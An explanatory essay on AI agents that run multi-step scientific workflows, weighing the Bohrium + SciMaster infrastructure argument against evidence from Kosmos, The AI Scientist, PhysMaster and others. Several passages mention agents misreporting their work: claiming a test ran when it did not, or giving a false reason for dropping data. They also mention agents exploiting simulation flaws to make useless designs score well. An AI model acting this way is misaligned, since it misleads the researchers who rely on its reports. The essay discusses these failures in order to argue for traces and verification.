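# AI agents that run multi-step scientific workflows: why they are called feasible and necessary, and what limits scaling them

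## What an agent-run scientific workflow is

An agent-run scientific workflow is a chain of research steps (reading, computing, experimenting, checking, reporting) that AI agents mostly carry out, while people set the question and judge the answer. Programs have done parts of this work since the 1960s. In the 2020s, large language models, which can write code and read papers in almost any field, began to replace programs built for a single problem, and several groups have since built systems that go from a question to a finished report. *Bohrium + SciMaster* (2025), a paper by the builders of the platform of the same name, argues that running such workflows at scale is now feasible and necessary. Whether that is true depends largely on what these systems do at each step and what they leave for others to check.

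In this setting, an agent is a language model that repeatedly plans, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. Computer scientists have used the word more loosely. In *Agentic Discovery*, Pauloski, Chard and Foster (2025) trace it to Carl Hewitt's actor model, in which programs interact only by sending messages, and they expect the term to stay ill-defined.

The model only produces text. The scaffold, the code around the model, supplies prompts, memory and tools and calls the model repeatedly in a loop. A tool call is model output in a fixed format that the scaffold treats as a request to run a function, such as searching the literature, executing Python code or moving a robot arm. The scaffold runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, therefore points out that evaluating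 "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. A failed run alone does not show which of them was at fault.

The execution trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's actions, inputs, outputs and intermediate files. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, a research agent may report that "the effect survived a second test" when that test never ran or gave a different answer. A validation gate is a check that an intermediate result must pass before the workflow continues. It can be a line of code that checks whether a script finished, or a judgement by a second model or a person.

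### One small study, from question to report

Suppose we want to know whether a program that recognises crop pests in photographs is harmed more by training-label mistakes concentrated in one species than by mistakes spread evenly across all species. The study is invented, but the workflow is that of The AI Scientist, a system for machine-learning research from the company Sakana AI and university collaborators. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in enough detail to follow how it works.

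The model begins with a prompt that names the research area and the available tools. It writes a proposal much like an abstract, with a problem, a method and an expected result, then queries a database of papers and reads the hits. If an existing paper is too similar, the system drops the idea; otherwise the model revises the proposal and may search again. A full trace records the queries and hits along with the surviving proposal, so a reader can later see which searches the agent did not make.

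Next, the model writes code to load one of the ten example datasets that the prompt lists from Hugging Face, a public repository. If the data is held elsewhere, a person downloads the files and adds instructions to the prompt. The model's only information about the dataset is the prompt's description and what its code prints, such as the number of images, the column names and perhaps the first few entries. The loading script remains as a record of where the data came from, though not necessarily of which version was used.

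The model then writes a plan and a Python script to carry it out, and the scaffold immediately runs the script with a one-hour limit. If the script looks up a column named "label" but the column is named "category" in the dataset, the interpreter stops and prints an error that names the missing column. The scaffold stores the message, marks the attempt as buggy and ends it. Each attempt is a node in a tree. With a set probability, the scaffold picks a buggy node and prompts the model to fix it; otherwise, it picks a working node and prompts the model to improve it. To fix this bug, the model receives the failed code and the error message and changes "label" to "category". The corrected script runs, and both versions stay in the tree.

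The accuracy measurements now go into a file, and a second script plots them. A model that can read images inspects the plot, and if the legend is missing or an axis is misleading, the node is marked as buggy again. By this point the node holds the script, the plan, any error, the running time, the measurements, the plotting code, comments on the code and plots, and a final status.

The result of a single run may be due to luck, because training starts from random numbers. The scaffold therefore repeats the experiment with other random seeds and computes a mean and a standard deviation. It also runs ablations, versions of the experiment with one component removed, to find which part produces the effect. In the pest study, the first run might show a gap of two percentage points between the two kinds of mistake. If four more runs showed that gaps of this size occur by chance, an honest report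 would give a null result.

Several of these checks work as validation gates. The first stage of a run ends when a basic prototype works, and the second ends when training has stabilized and the code has run on at least two datasets. The last two stages end when the computing budget runs out. These checks test whether the code runs and the figures are legible, but not whether the script measures what the plan describes. For example, a script that corrupted the test labels along with the training labels would still run, train stably and produce a clean figure. A second model writes a critique of the code, which is saved in the node's record, but a node counts as sound once it has run and its figures have passed.

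A model then drafts the paper from the stored results, searches for work to cite in up to 20 rounds, notes a reason for each citation, and revises after checks on formatting and captions. The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours. The paper is much smaller than the trace, which also contains the failed scripts and abandoned branches. Readers need those too, because the number of variants the system tried affects how surprising the best one is.

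### One step or the whole cycle

Software has automated single research steps for decades, but the gains can be disappointing. Pauloski and colleagues give the example of MOFA, a workflow that searches for metal-organic frameworks, porous materials that can capture carbon dioxide. A generative model proposes components, code assembles them into candidate structures, simulations screen the candidates and estimate how much gas they hold, and the results are used to retrain the model. MOFA can identify thousands of stable candidates an hour. But people still have to read the literature beforehand, make the promising materials in a laboratory afterwards, and use what they learn to start the next round, so most of that speed is wasted. Pauloski and colleagues conclude that speeding up decisions would help more than speeding up any single task. That is a forecast drawn from one case, and it assumes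 that agents would decide about as well as the people they replace. Laboratory synthesis would also still take time, even if agents made the decisions.

Running the whole cycle means that the result of one step determines the next. The survey *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026) uses the same criterion, counting only systems whose new evidence feeds back into research decisions. Much current work does not meet it. Laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems in biomedicine, but *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal".

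Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, divide the range from tool to autonomous system into four levels. At level 1 a model makes one kind of prediction and a person does everything else. At level 2 an agent carries out a stretch of work towards a goal that a person supplies: given the goal and a set of tools, it takes a finite series of actions and then hands back control. At level 3 the agent runs the cycle itself, without a fixed end. Wei and colleagues write the ideal policy π\*, the rule by which such an agent would choose its actions, as

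π\* = arg max E[ Σₜ γᵗ · I(Hₜ ; sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ is what the agent knows at step t, including its evidence so far; aₜ is the action it takes; and Hₜ is its current set of hypotheses. I is the information that the next state gives about those hypotheses. The best policy maximizes the expected total of this information over all future steps, with later gains discounted by γ, a number between 0 and 1. At Level 4, which remains a prospect, agents would invent new instruments and theoretical frameworks.

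The formula does not describe working software. In The AI Scientist, a language model picks which working experiment to extend, based on things like performance and the quality of the plots. The levels also describe how a system is used as much as the system itself. The same system is an assistant if a scientist reads every result before allowing the next step, and closer to a level 3 partner if the scientist lets it run overnight and reads the report in the morning.

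### From DENDRAL to Kosmos

DENDRAL, begun in 1965, was the first application of AI to a problem of scientific reasoning, according to its builders (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, *DENDRAL*, 1993). It worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry, a technique that breaks a molecule into fragments and sorts them by mass. A planning program turned the data into constraints. A generator then listed every arrangement of atoms that met them, each exactly once, and a testing program predicted each candidate's spectrum and discarded the poor matches. In a sample session, a chemist gives the generator the formula C₁₂H₁₄O and nine further facts or assumptions about the compound, and it returns 47 possible structures.

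The builders had proved the generating algorithm complete, so any structure missing from the list had been excluded by a constraint that someone had stated. They also expected the programs to keep a trace of their reasoning steps, the starting conditions, the intermediate conclusions and everything the chemist had typed, including mistakes. The programs gave no interactive explanations, but a chemist could inspect each inference by reading this record. Language models offer no real equivalent, because their traces hold what the model wrote and what the tools returned, while the computation that led from one to the other is spread over billions of numerical weights. After two decades of work, Lindsay and colleagues concluded that assisting problem solvers is a more realistic goal than doing their jobs for them.

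The robot scientists added physical experiments. Adam, built by a group at Aberystwyth University, formed hypotheses from a computer model of yeast metabolism, designed experiments to test them, ran the experiments with robotic equipment, interpreted the data and repeated the cycle. It could start about 1,000 new experiments a day, according to *Representation of research hypotheses*. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, credit it with identifying twelve genes responsible for catalysing particular reactions in yeast, and manual experiments later confirmed its conclusions. In *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research*, Adam's builders describe complete records as a natural by-product of how such machines work. However, Adam could only test hypotheses that its model of yeast could express. *Automated Biomedical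 Research Laboratories*, a recent review, treats Adam and its successor Eve, which looked for drugs, as the template for today's self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and robots carry them out.

The AI Scientist uses a general language model instead of that kind of built-in model. Its makers first described it in a 2024 preprint and published a fuller account in *Nature* in 2026. The system handles every step from the idea to the manuscript and reviews its own paper, but only for experiments that run entirely on a computer. With the organisers' consent, Yamada and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three, a paper with a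 negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two did not reach the threshold. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as it had planned from the start.

The workshop accepted one of the system's three papers, but it accepted 70% of all submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The team's own readers judged none of the three good enough for the main conference. Three papers with a 70% chance each would produce one acceptance or none about a fifth of the time, so this result doesn't show whether the system's papers were worse than the average submission or as good. The team had also picked the three from a larger output, partly by checking that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, but did not edit the papers. Common faults in the system's work included naive ideas, wrong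 implementations and inaccurate citations. The system used models from 2025 or earlier, which newer ones have long since surpassed.

The company Edison Scientific presented Kosmos in November 2025. A scientist gives the system a dataset and an objective, and it runs for up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the system reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code in an average run. About 200 separate agent sessions share this work. After each cycle, the system writes summaries of the findings into a common store, which its makers call a world model, and uses the store to propose the next tasks. Dividing the work among sessions that share a store is one way around the limited time horizon of any single agent. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

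One Kosmos run shows the whole workflow on real data. Kosmos received measurements of small molecules in the brains of mice, some of which had cooled into a torpor-like state that protects the brain from injury. Its task was to find what in their metabolism might explain the protection. It checked that the groups were balanced, put the values on a logarithmic scale, and found that the metabolism of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, had changed most. Levels of precursors had fallen and levels of finished nucleotides had risen, which fits recycling of old material. A literature agent found papers that describe such recycling as a way to save energy in the cold. Kosmos then tested the rival explanation, that the brain was making nucleotides from scratch, and rejected it because it found no supporting correlation.

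The scientists who collected the data had reached the same main conclusion in work they had not yet published, and the two sets of effect sizes agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). The reproduction went beyond the human analysis only in rejecting the rival explanation, and the data did not fully support that step. The dataset recorded amounts at a single moment, and only measurements over time could have settled how fast each process was running.

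A wider check supports the same conclusion. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and asked experts to test each one without seeing the code or papers behind it. The experts found 79.4% accurate overall: 85.5% of statements from data analysis (47 of 55), 82.1% of those from the literature (23 of 28), and 57.9% of those that combined the two into an interpretation (11 of 19). The last figure is rough because the sample is small, and a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 77% would be compatible with it. It still matters, because a paper makes its claim through interpretation. Every statement in a Kosmos report cites a paper or a notebook of code, so errors can be found, but someone still has to look for them. Kosmos's makers also say that picking out the valuable results takes experts a lot of time. Collaborating scientists estimated that the work in a 20-cycle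 run would take them about six months, but that estimate doesn't measure how much of the work was worth doing.

### Use in late 2026

Systems of this kind are now commercial products. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists* (2026) describes an app, released on 30 June, that has a coordinating agent with more than 60 ready-made skills and connectors, can carry out multi-step research, and keeps an auditable history for every output. On 16 November OpenAI announced on its news page, *Science*, that it would offer 200,000 researchers free access to its frontier models. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 032* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track* that Google is offering 10,000 scientists six months of its agent platform Antigravity, with links to more than 30 life-science databases. The same issue describes a preprint in which thousands of agents worked in parallel on one atlas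 of gene activity in the brain and finished in minutes what the researchers think would take people months.

The best evidence on how scientists use AI suggests more modest use than the offers of access might imply. In *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists on one of the company's plans. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages, and scientists came back to clarify, check or revise the output after about a third of their requests. The sample leaves out anyone who mainly uses other companies' tools. Counting messages will also understate work like that done with Kosmos, because a twelve-hour run may begin with a single message. Even so, most of these scientists' requests were for the kind of help an assistant would give.

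## The case for shared infrastructure

Prototype research agents usually come with tools, memory and records that one team built for its own system, so other groups can seldom call the tools, replay the runs or learn from the failures. *Bohrium + SciMaster* takes the infrastructure view, arguing that the main bottleneck in agent-run science is "no longer model capability alone" but a lack of shared environments, tools and traces that agents can use. Many of the system's builders are at the Beijing company DP Technology or at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

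### Why feasible, and why necessary

The claim of feasibility rests on three developments. Many scientific programs can now run behind stable interfaces, so an agent can send inputs in a set format, have the job scheduled on a shared computer and receive a result with a record of the call. Developers have also begun to build and test tools specifically for agents, among them ChemToolBench in chemistry and X-Master, an agent that uses tools by writing code. Laboratory software such as ChemOS 2.0 and the builders' own UniLabOS can also pass an experiment to instruments much as a scheduler passes a job to a computer. All of this already exists somewhere and none of it depends on a better language model, so scaling up looks like a matter of connecting the pieces.

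Shared infrastructure is said to be necessary for two reasons. First, AI speeds up the production of hypotheses, analyses and manuscripts, which strains peer review. A referee who sees only the manuscript must trust the computation or redo it, but with a trace of the computation, the referee or a program can check a particular step. Second, even before agents, research had come to depend on long chains of software, data and instruments, which are hard to manage with what the builders call "small-workshop" practices. For example, a pipeline that consists of one student's scripts on one group's cluster may stop working when the student leaves.

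Together these arguments make a stronger case than the claim that agents save time. If AI-assisted output is going to grow anyway, science needs records that others can check, and records are easier to check when they share a format. The pressure on referees is a reason to want traces, which people can also attach to work they did themselves, but it isn't a reason to run more agents, which would add to the output. The older argument supports agents more directly, because documenting a long pipeline is tedious for people, and software that runs the pipeline can log every step.

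### Four bottlenecks

The builders say that scientific tools are becoming callable, but also that most are not ready for agents. These claims are compatible if "feasible" means that some groups have shown how to do it, and the four bottlenecks describe the situation at other groups.

Without a record of an agent's intermediate states, others can't inspect its run, compare it with another or repeat it under the same conditions. Suppose an engineer is simulating airflow around a car, and the solver keeps crashing. She makes the mesh coarser near the wheels until the program runs, then reports the drag. If she overwrites the settings file, nobody can later tell whether the drag figure depends on that change. An agent may make dozens of such choices overnight. Laboratories lose information in a similar way. *UniLabOS* (2025), which describes a laboratory software platform, reports that device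 settings, calibration states and room conditions often end up in free-text notes or are lost.

Even a sound plan fails if the tools cannot carry it out. A laboratory may own a heater with an old serial port, a newer robot on the local network and an analyser with a proprietary protocol. Each needs its own driver, and their output formats are incompatible. A technician learns each machine's quirks, but an agent has only what the interface returns, so even a simple instruction such as "heat to 80 degrees and stir for an hour" may never reach the hardware in a usable form. Scientific software has similar problems, such as hidden state and fragile file formats. An agent-ready tool has a stable programmatic interface with stated inputs, outputs and limits, and it records each call.

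Prototypes are also hard to move or compare. *EvoMaster* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, describes how each field rebuilds its own model access, tool handling, logging and error recovery. Two teams building agents to design battery electrolytes may therefore end up with systems tied to different clusters and judged by different measures of success. If one agent finds a better electrolyte, it will be hard to tell whether its planning, its data or a larger computing budget was responsible.

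The last bottleneck is that one run seldom benefits other work. An agent might fail ten times before it finds a mesh that lets a flow solver cope with sharp corners. If that lesson stays in one project's logs, an agent elsewhere will have to repeat the search. The builders want every run to record its successes, failures, times, costs and validation results in a common store, so that a fix can reach everyone who uses the solver.

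### The proposed system, layer by layer

Bohrium is the execution layer, and the search for a better battery electrolyte uses all of it. Science Navigator turns papers and patents into searchable text, tables and chemical structures, and links each extracted fact to its source. A scheduler called Lebesgue sends simulations to cloud machines, supercomputers or specialised processors and records what each job costs. UniLabOS operates the instruments for experiments. Every tool on the platform must have at least defined inputs and outputs, an environment in which the run can be repeated, and an auditable record.

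UniLabOS shows what that contract involves when the tool is a physical object. The software classes a vial as something that holds material, a pump as something that acts, and a heater-stirrer as both. It keeps one map of what contains what and another of where material can physically move, through tubing or within reach of a robot arm. Before a command goes out, the software can run it in a simulated laboratory to catch collisions, and a local computer checks that the device is free. The software treats moving a liquid as a separate operation and updates the record only together with a check that the movement took place. *UniLabOS* reports demonstrations in four real settings, from a single liquid-handling workstation to an electrolyte facility spread over several machines. These demonstrations cover coordination between instruments but don't test whether an agent chooses good experiments.

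Models and knowledge make up the middle layer. A general model called Innovator is meant to interpret the question and plan the work. Domain models, trained on molecules or atomic structures, can predict the properties of many candidate electrolytes with little computation, and smaller models do routine jobs such as extracting data from documents. SciencePedia, an online encyclopedia, stores scientific statements with the assumptions and reasoning behind them, and an open-source community called DeepModeling supplies simulation programs. Innovator had no stable release when the paper appeared, and its builders describe it more as a role in the system than as a finished model. At least one of their agents, FlowXMaster, which runs flow simulations, used an outside model, GLM-4.5V.

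SciMaster, the orchestration layer, turns a goal into a chain of steps, assigns them to agents and schedules the tools. For the electrolyte, one agent might collect known formulations from the literature while another simulates candidates and a third plans the laboratory work. SciMaster saves versions of intermediate results, so a run can return to an earlier candidate, and it sets validation gates between steps. Some gates only check data format or parameter bounds, while others test for numerical stability or experimental feasibility. People set the goal and the limits, and supervise the riskier laboratory steps.

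Traces are supposed to help the shared infrastructure improve with use. If many runs fail because a solver rejects a certain kind of mesh, its maintainers can add a check that catches the mesh before the job starts. Changes to checks, workflow templates and the rules for choosing tools can come quickly, while correcting the knowledge base and retraining models take longer. The builders call this loop a flywheel and expect it to draw on millions of scientific users.

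They also concede that "signals are noisy, credit assignment across tools is non-trivial". If an electrolyte performs badly in the laboratory, the cause could be a misread table in an old paper, a poor prediction, a faulty pump or a bad idea. The trace records the order of events, which may not identify the cause. Comparing thousands of runs would help if they differed in only one tool, but users bring different problems and goals, so the runs will differ in many other ways. The builders describe this work as exploratory and give no before-and-after figures for any tool that improved in this way. This gap is serious because learning from everyone's runs is the main thing a shared platform could do that a well-organised private toolbox could not.

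### Eleven agents and what they save

The main evidence in *Bohrium + SciMaster* is a set of eleven agents built on the platform. In December 2025, four were in production, one was close to production and six were prototypes. The figures below combine the paper's overview with its one-page description of each agent.

| Agent and task | Status | Time before → with the agent | Evidence of correctness |
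|---|---|---|---|
| PharmMaster: drug patents | Production | Patent landscape: about 10 days → under 1; patent risk of one molecule: about 2 days → 10 minutes | About 90% recognition of claims covering families of molecules; "low" false-positive rate |
| SurveyMaster: literature surveys | Production | One or two PhD-level researchers for a month or more → 40–80 page draft in about 4 hours | None given |
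| PaSaMaster: literature search | Production | 2–3 hours → about 3 minutes | "High recall", no figure |
| MatMaster: electrolytes and other materials | Production | Months → days | Up to about 80% fewer invalid experiments |
| PhysMaster: theoretical and computational physics | Near production | About a month → a day | Agreement with expert analysis in one case |
| ML-Master: machine-learning experiments | Prototype | Several days → 12 hours | "Competitive" benchmark results |
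| PDEMaster: simulations from equations described in words | Prototype | Several days → under 1 hour | One worked example |
| SpecMaster: molecular structure from spectra | Prototype | Days → minutes | First answer right more than 50% of the time |
| OPT-Master: optimisation problems | Prototype | Weeks → hours | About 40 points more accurate than a language model with heuristics |
| FlowXMaster: fluid simulation | Prototype | No manual time given | None given |
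| AMTechMaster: metal 3D printing | Prototype | No manual time given | None given |

These savings are large if they are even roughly right. But most of the entries measure how soon an answer arrives, and the value of a fast answer depends on how much checking it needs. SpecMaster's first structure may be wrong almost half the time, so a chemist still has to test it. SurveyMaster takes four hours to produce a draft based on about a thousand papers, while the comparison figure of a month or more is the human effort needed to produce a survey.

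PharmMaster's figures show why it matters which error rate a paper reports. Before a company develops a drug, it needs to know whether someone else's patent covers the molecule. A false positive, a warning about a patent that doesn't apply, wastes a lawyer's time, but a false negative can let the company spend years on a drug it may not be allowed to sell. The paper calls the false-positive rate low, based on internal evaluations, but gives no false-negative rate. It reports about 90% recognition of Markush structures, the formulas patents use to claim a whole family of molecules. If the other 10% include a blocking patent, the ten-minute answer could leave the company worse off than no answer.

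The baselines are informal too. No entry gives the number of tasks timed or includes a comparison group that did the same work by hand, and the figures for one case have since changed. In December 2025, the lattice physics analysis was said to take people about a month and PhysMaster under a day. Three months later, *Automated Extraction of Collins–Soper Kernel from Lattice QCD* (Tan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) said the time for the same task had fallen from months to a few hours. The saving is large either way, but these figures are estimates, not measurements.

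Outsiders had limited means of checking, because only MatMaster and SpecMaster, one production agent and one prototype, were open for online trials through the SciMaster homepage when the paper came out. The builders also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. DP Technology sells Bohrium, Uni-Lab and SciMaster as "Science-as-a-Service", the same phrase the paper uses for its vision of the future. Linfeng Zhang, the paper's first author, is the company's co-founder and chief scientist. He says its customers include more than 1,000 universities and research organisations and 150 companies (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Those numbers are evidence of demand, but customers can value a tool for its speed without having measured its errors.

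The builders attribute the savings to "infrastructure-level design choices" rather than to any one model or algorithm, but a comparison with people working by hand can't show that. Testing the claim would require running the same model on the same tasks with and without the platform, and the table contains no such test.

### What the group found later

Papers from the same group have since supplied some of the missing evidence, including measured error rates for the literature-search agent. Du, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Recursive Self-Evolving Agentic Literature Retrieval*, tested the agent, PaSaMaster, on 244 requests from 38 disciplines. One request was for empirical studies, published in any of three named journals between 2023 and October 2025, in which several hospitals jointly train medical-imaging models without pooling their data. A paper counts as correct only if it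 meets every condition in the request.

PaSaMaster's top 20 results contained 33% of the target papers on average, and 23% of the papers it returned were targets. "High recall" was too generous a description, at least for demanding requests, but PaSaMaster was still the best of the eleven systems tested, ahead of Google Scholar Labs at 29% and 19%. It returned no invented or misdescribed sources, because it ranks only papers retrieved from verified collections. It cost $0.05 a query, against $6.06 for GPT-5.2 with search tools, so it may suit a researcher who wants a cheap start on a reading list. The comparison didn't include a person searching for two or three hours, so the claimed time saving remains untested. Science Navigator, the platform's own search service, found only 19% of the targets when used alone, fewer than any of the general models with web search, so a good searchable collection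 evidently needs a good planner as well.

The lattice case is now easier to judge. Lattice QCD computes the behaviour of quarks and gluons on a grid of points in space and time. PhysMaster's task was to extract the Collins–Soper kernel K, a function that connects measurements of quarks' sideways motion made at different energies. Leaving out corrections that shrink as momentum grows, the central formula is

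K = ln[ (H₂ · f₁) / (H₁ · f₂) ] / ln(P₁ / P₂)

Here f₁ and f₂ are wave functions of a particle moving at momenta P₁ and P₂, and H₁ and H₂ are correction factors from theory. Obtaining f₁ and f₂ from noisy data is the hard part. PhysMaster fitted the raw lattice signals, removed known divergences, replaced the noisiest part of each signal with a smooth fitted curve, converted the result into wave functions, and extrapolated to infinite momentum.

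PhysMaster's answer agreed with an earlier human analysis within the uncertainties, but the lattice data came from that analysis. The agent also had the earlier results in its reference library and compared its answer with them in its last stage. People supplied the formula that stabilised the result at large distances, where the signal is weakest. Tan and colleagues note that this formula makes the result depend on a model and that PhysMaster did not generate the lattice data itself. The case is good evidence that an agent can complete a long analysis quickly when people already know roughly what the answer should be, but it doesn't establish how often the agent would be right about an unknown quantity.

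A broader test suggests that it would often be wrong. Miao, Jin and colleagues (2025) built 100 tasks from articles in *Physical Review Letters* for *Advancing and Evaluating AI Agents for Frontier Physics Research*, which they have since revised to include newer models. Experts estimated that each task would take a specialised PhD student more than six hours. With GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since superseded, PhysMaster scored 51.08 out of 100, and the general coding agent Codex scored 48.62 with the same model. In high-energy physics, the field of the lattice case, PhysMaster scored 40.48 and another general agent, OpenClaw, scored 49.92.

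Miao and colleagues found that PhysMaster left fewer tasks incomplete than a simple agent loop, and that the remaining failures increasingly involved analytical reasoning and specialist knowledge. A catalogue of callable tools wouldn't directly fix a wrong derivation. But the researchers switched off web search and external knowledge services during the test to prevent leaks, so the results don't show how much a fuller platform would have helped.

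EvoMaster, the group's general framework for building such agents, allows a comparison missing from the table of eleven agents. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in four scaffolds on ten benchmarks. EvoMaster averaged 58.02%, Codex 40.29%, OpenHands 39.84% and OpenClaw 32.39%. In these tests, the scaffold mattered more than the model. With two other models in place of GPT-5.4, EvoMaster averaged 55.66% and 63.65%.

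EvoMaster's advantage varied widely around the average. On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate facts on the web, EvoMaster scored 74.25% and the best rival 32.50%. On the three benchmarks that the paper groups as practical scientific problem solving, EvoMaster beat Codex by only 2.5, 0.4 and 1.5 percentage points. EvoMaster also ran workflows designed for particular benchmarks, including a four-stage routine of solving, criticising, rewriting and selecting for one set of exam questions, while its rivals were general-purpose agents. These results are evidence for careful engineering of the scaffold, but weaker evidence for a platform shared by many institutions, which was not part of the comparison.

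The group has also built ways for agents to learn from earlier runs. ML-Master 2.0, described in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026), separates temporary details from stable knowledge and reusable lessons, and retrieves relevant lessons at the start of a new task. EvoMaster can turn the record of a finished study into a skill, a prompt or part of a workflow, which can be subject to an automatic test or a person's approval before later studies use it. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks mainly show breadth across tasks. They do not report whether agents do better on later studies because of earlier ones, which is the effect the flywheel is supposed to produce.

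In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, an independent group (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, 2026) took a more modest approach. They connected an existing commercial coding agent, Claude Code, to prediction models, a map of possible reactions, and their own database of about 15 million quantum-mechanical calculations of crystals, rather than writing a new agent. When asked for a non-toxic solar-cell material that nobody had yet tried in a cell, the agent made 45 tool calls in 4 minutes and 20 seconds. It dropped its first candidate because the best synthesis released too little energy to give an ordered compound. It then chose Sr₂ZnP₂ and predicted that its band gap, which determines the light it can absorb, was 1.63 electronvolts. The team later calculated a band gap of 1.50 and a direct gap of 1.64, which put the prediction within the model's expected error.

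With web search alone, the same agent proposed what the literature already discusses. Each answer came from a single run, so these are examples, not success rates. They still support the infrastructure view's central idea that an agent's results depend on what it can access. But Pires and colleagues say a frontier coding agent can already write, run and debug this kind of simulation unaided, and they think access to the data mattered more than the tools. One research group provided that access through its own database and a standard connection protocol, without a common platform for the whole field.

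## Rival views of what limits agent-run science

The builders of Bohrium and SciMaster would fund shared tools and records next. Others who build or study research agents would instead fund laboratories to test what agents propose, training to make models handle evidence better, or ways to keep scientists in charge of what agents investigate. Still others doubt that science would gain much from producing results faster.

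### Cheap ideas and slow tests

On the checking view, the main limit is the capacity to verify what agents produce. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers. The essay takes its terms from the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that science advances through conjectures and refutations. It argues that agents have made conjectures easy to produce, but that refutations are still slow and expensive because they remain "physical and institutional".

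José Penadés's team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before the team had published its answer, Penadés gave the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent that generates and ranks hypotheses. Within two days it returned five explanations, and the top one matched the team's finding that some superbugs acquire tails from viruses and use them to jump between host species. According to the essay, having the idea at the start would have saved the team years. But Penadés knew it was correct only because his team had already done the laboratory work. A team that started with the five explanations would still have had to test them, so the time saved depends on how much of the decade was spent finding the idea rather than proving it.

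Automated laboratories would help, but cells still need time to grow and reactions need time to run. Google DeepMind makes an exception for much of mathematics and computer science, where computers can check results, although one of its researchers warns of "proof indigestion" there too. In the essay, the company asks governments to open up experimental facilities, build automated ones, and provide datasets that agents can use, which is also part of the remedy in the infrastructure view. It has a commercial interest in its further request that governments help scientists get access to agents. Its main claim, that agents like its own produce ideas faster than anyone can test them, less obviously serves that interest.

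Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), at the same company, have since treated the problem as one of economics. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, they expect the cost of a new hypothesis to approach zero while the cost of a physical test stays high, so more hypotheses would only lengthen the queue for testing. They consider two ways around the queue. Agents could test hypotheses on existing data, but such data mostly reveals correlations, not causes. Agents could also intervene in a simulation and observe the result, but simulations are often crude, and agents are good at finding flaws in them that make a useless design score well. They would therefore use both methods to screen hypotheses before physical tests, and would have agents weigh the cost of a test against what it might achieve.

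### Who answers for an agent's work

An agent's explanation of a result deserves less trust than a colleague's, according to Mo (2026) in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. We can't inspect a colleague's brain either, but we accept their explanations because they have a reputation to lose, institutions can punish misconduct, and we can ask follow-up questions. Suppose a postdoc drops three readings from a dataset. The supervisor can ask why, and the postdoc knows that a false answer could end their career. An agent will also give a reason, but that may not be why it dropped the readings, and the agent loses nothing if the answer is false.

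Mo would replace this social accountability with an observable workflow, which automatically keeps an execution trace and links each conclusion to the data and experiments behind it. The model's internal workings can stay obscure. Mo relies on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how someone arrives at an idea and how others justify it. August Kekulé said he had discovered the structure of benzene in a dream, but the evidence that followed made it science.

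The old system was less dependable than this argument implies. Mo also cites a 2015 project in which only 36% of psychology studies replicated, even though the researchers behind them all had reputations to lose. A person still submits the paper when an agent does the work, so accountability does not disappear. Mo agrees that people must remain accountable, and wants papers to state what AI contributed, which model and settings produced it, and who was responsible for verifying each contribution. Eren and Perez (2025), in *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly propose that AI should not be listed as an author and that papers should include a section listing the AI's tasks and the people who supervised them.

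Naming a responsible person helps only if that person can do the checking. Mo imagines a biology laboratory whose AI suggests 10,000 variants of a compound, 1% of which rely on quirks in the data instead of real biology. If the responsible person checks 100 variants at random, the chance of finding at least one bad variant is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and nearly all the others will remain. The quirks may also give the bad variants some of the best scores, so that they take up much of the shortlist. Mo therefore proposes three levels of review: automatic checks, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and full review of high-stakes claims.

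Tomašev and colleagues would instead give the agents themselves reputations, kept in cryptographically verifiable records, and set rules for credit and liability. Such a record could help a laboratory choose a reliable agent. But it wouldn't restrain the agent as fear of disgrace restrains a person, so the pressure to ensure reliable work would have to fall on the agent's owner or maker.

### How fast the gap could grow

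Mo calls the distance between scientific output and our ability to verify it the verification gap, and estimates that the gap could grow by a factor of 2⁸ (256) to 2¹⁵ (32,768) within five years. The estimate starts from agents' time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that this horizon had doubled every seven months, and every four months in 2024–2025. Over five years, the slower rate gives about 8.6 doublings, rounded down to 8, and the faster rate gives 15.

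More generally, if output doubles every d months and checking capacity doubles every c months, the ratio between them grows over five years by a factor of

2^(60/d − 60/c)

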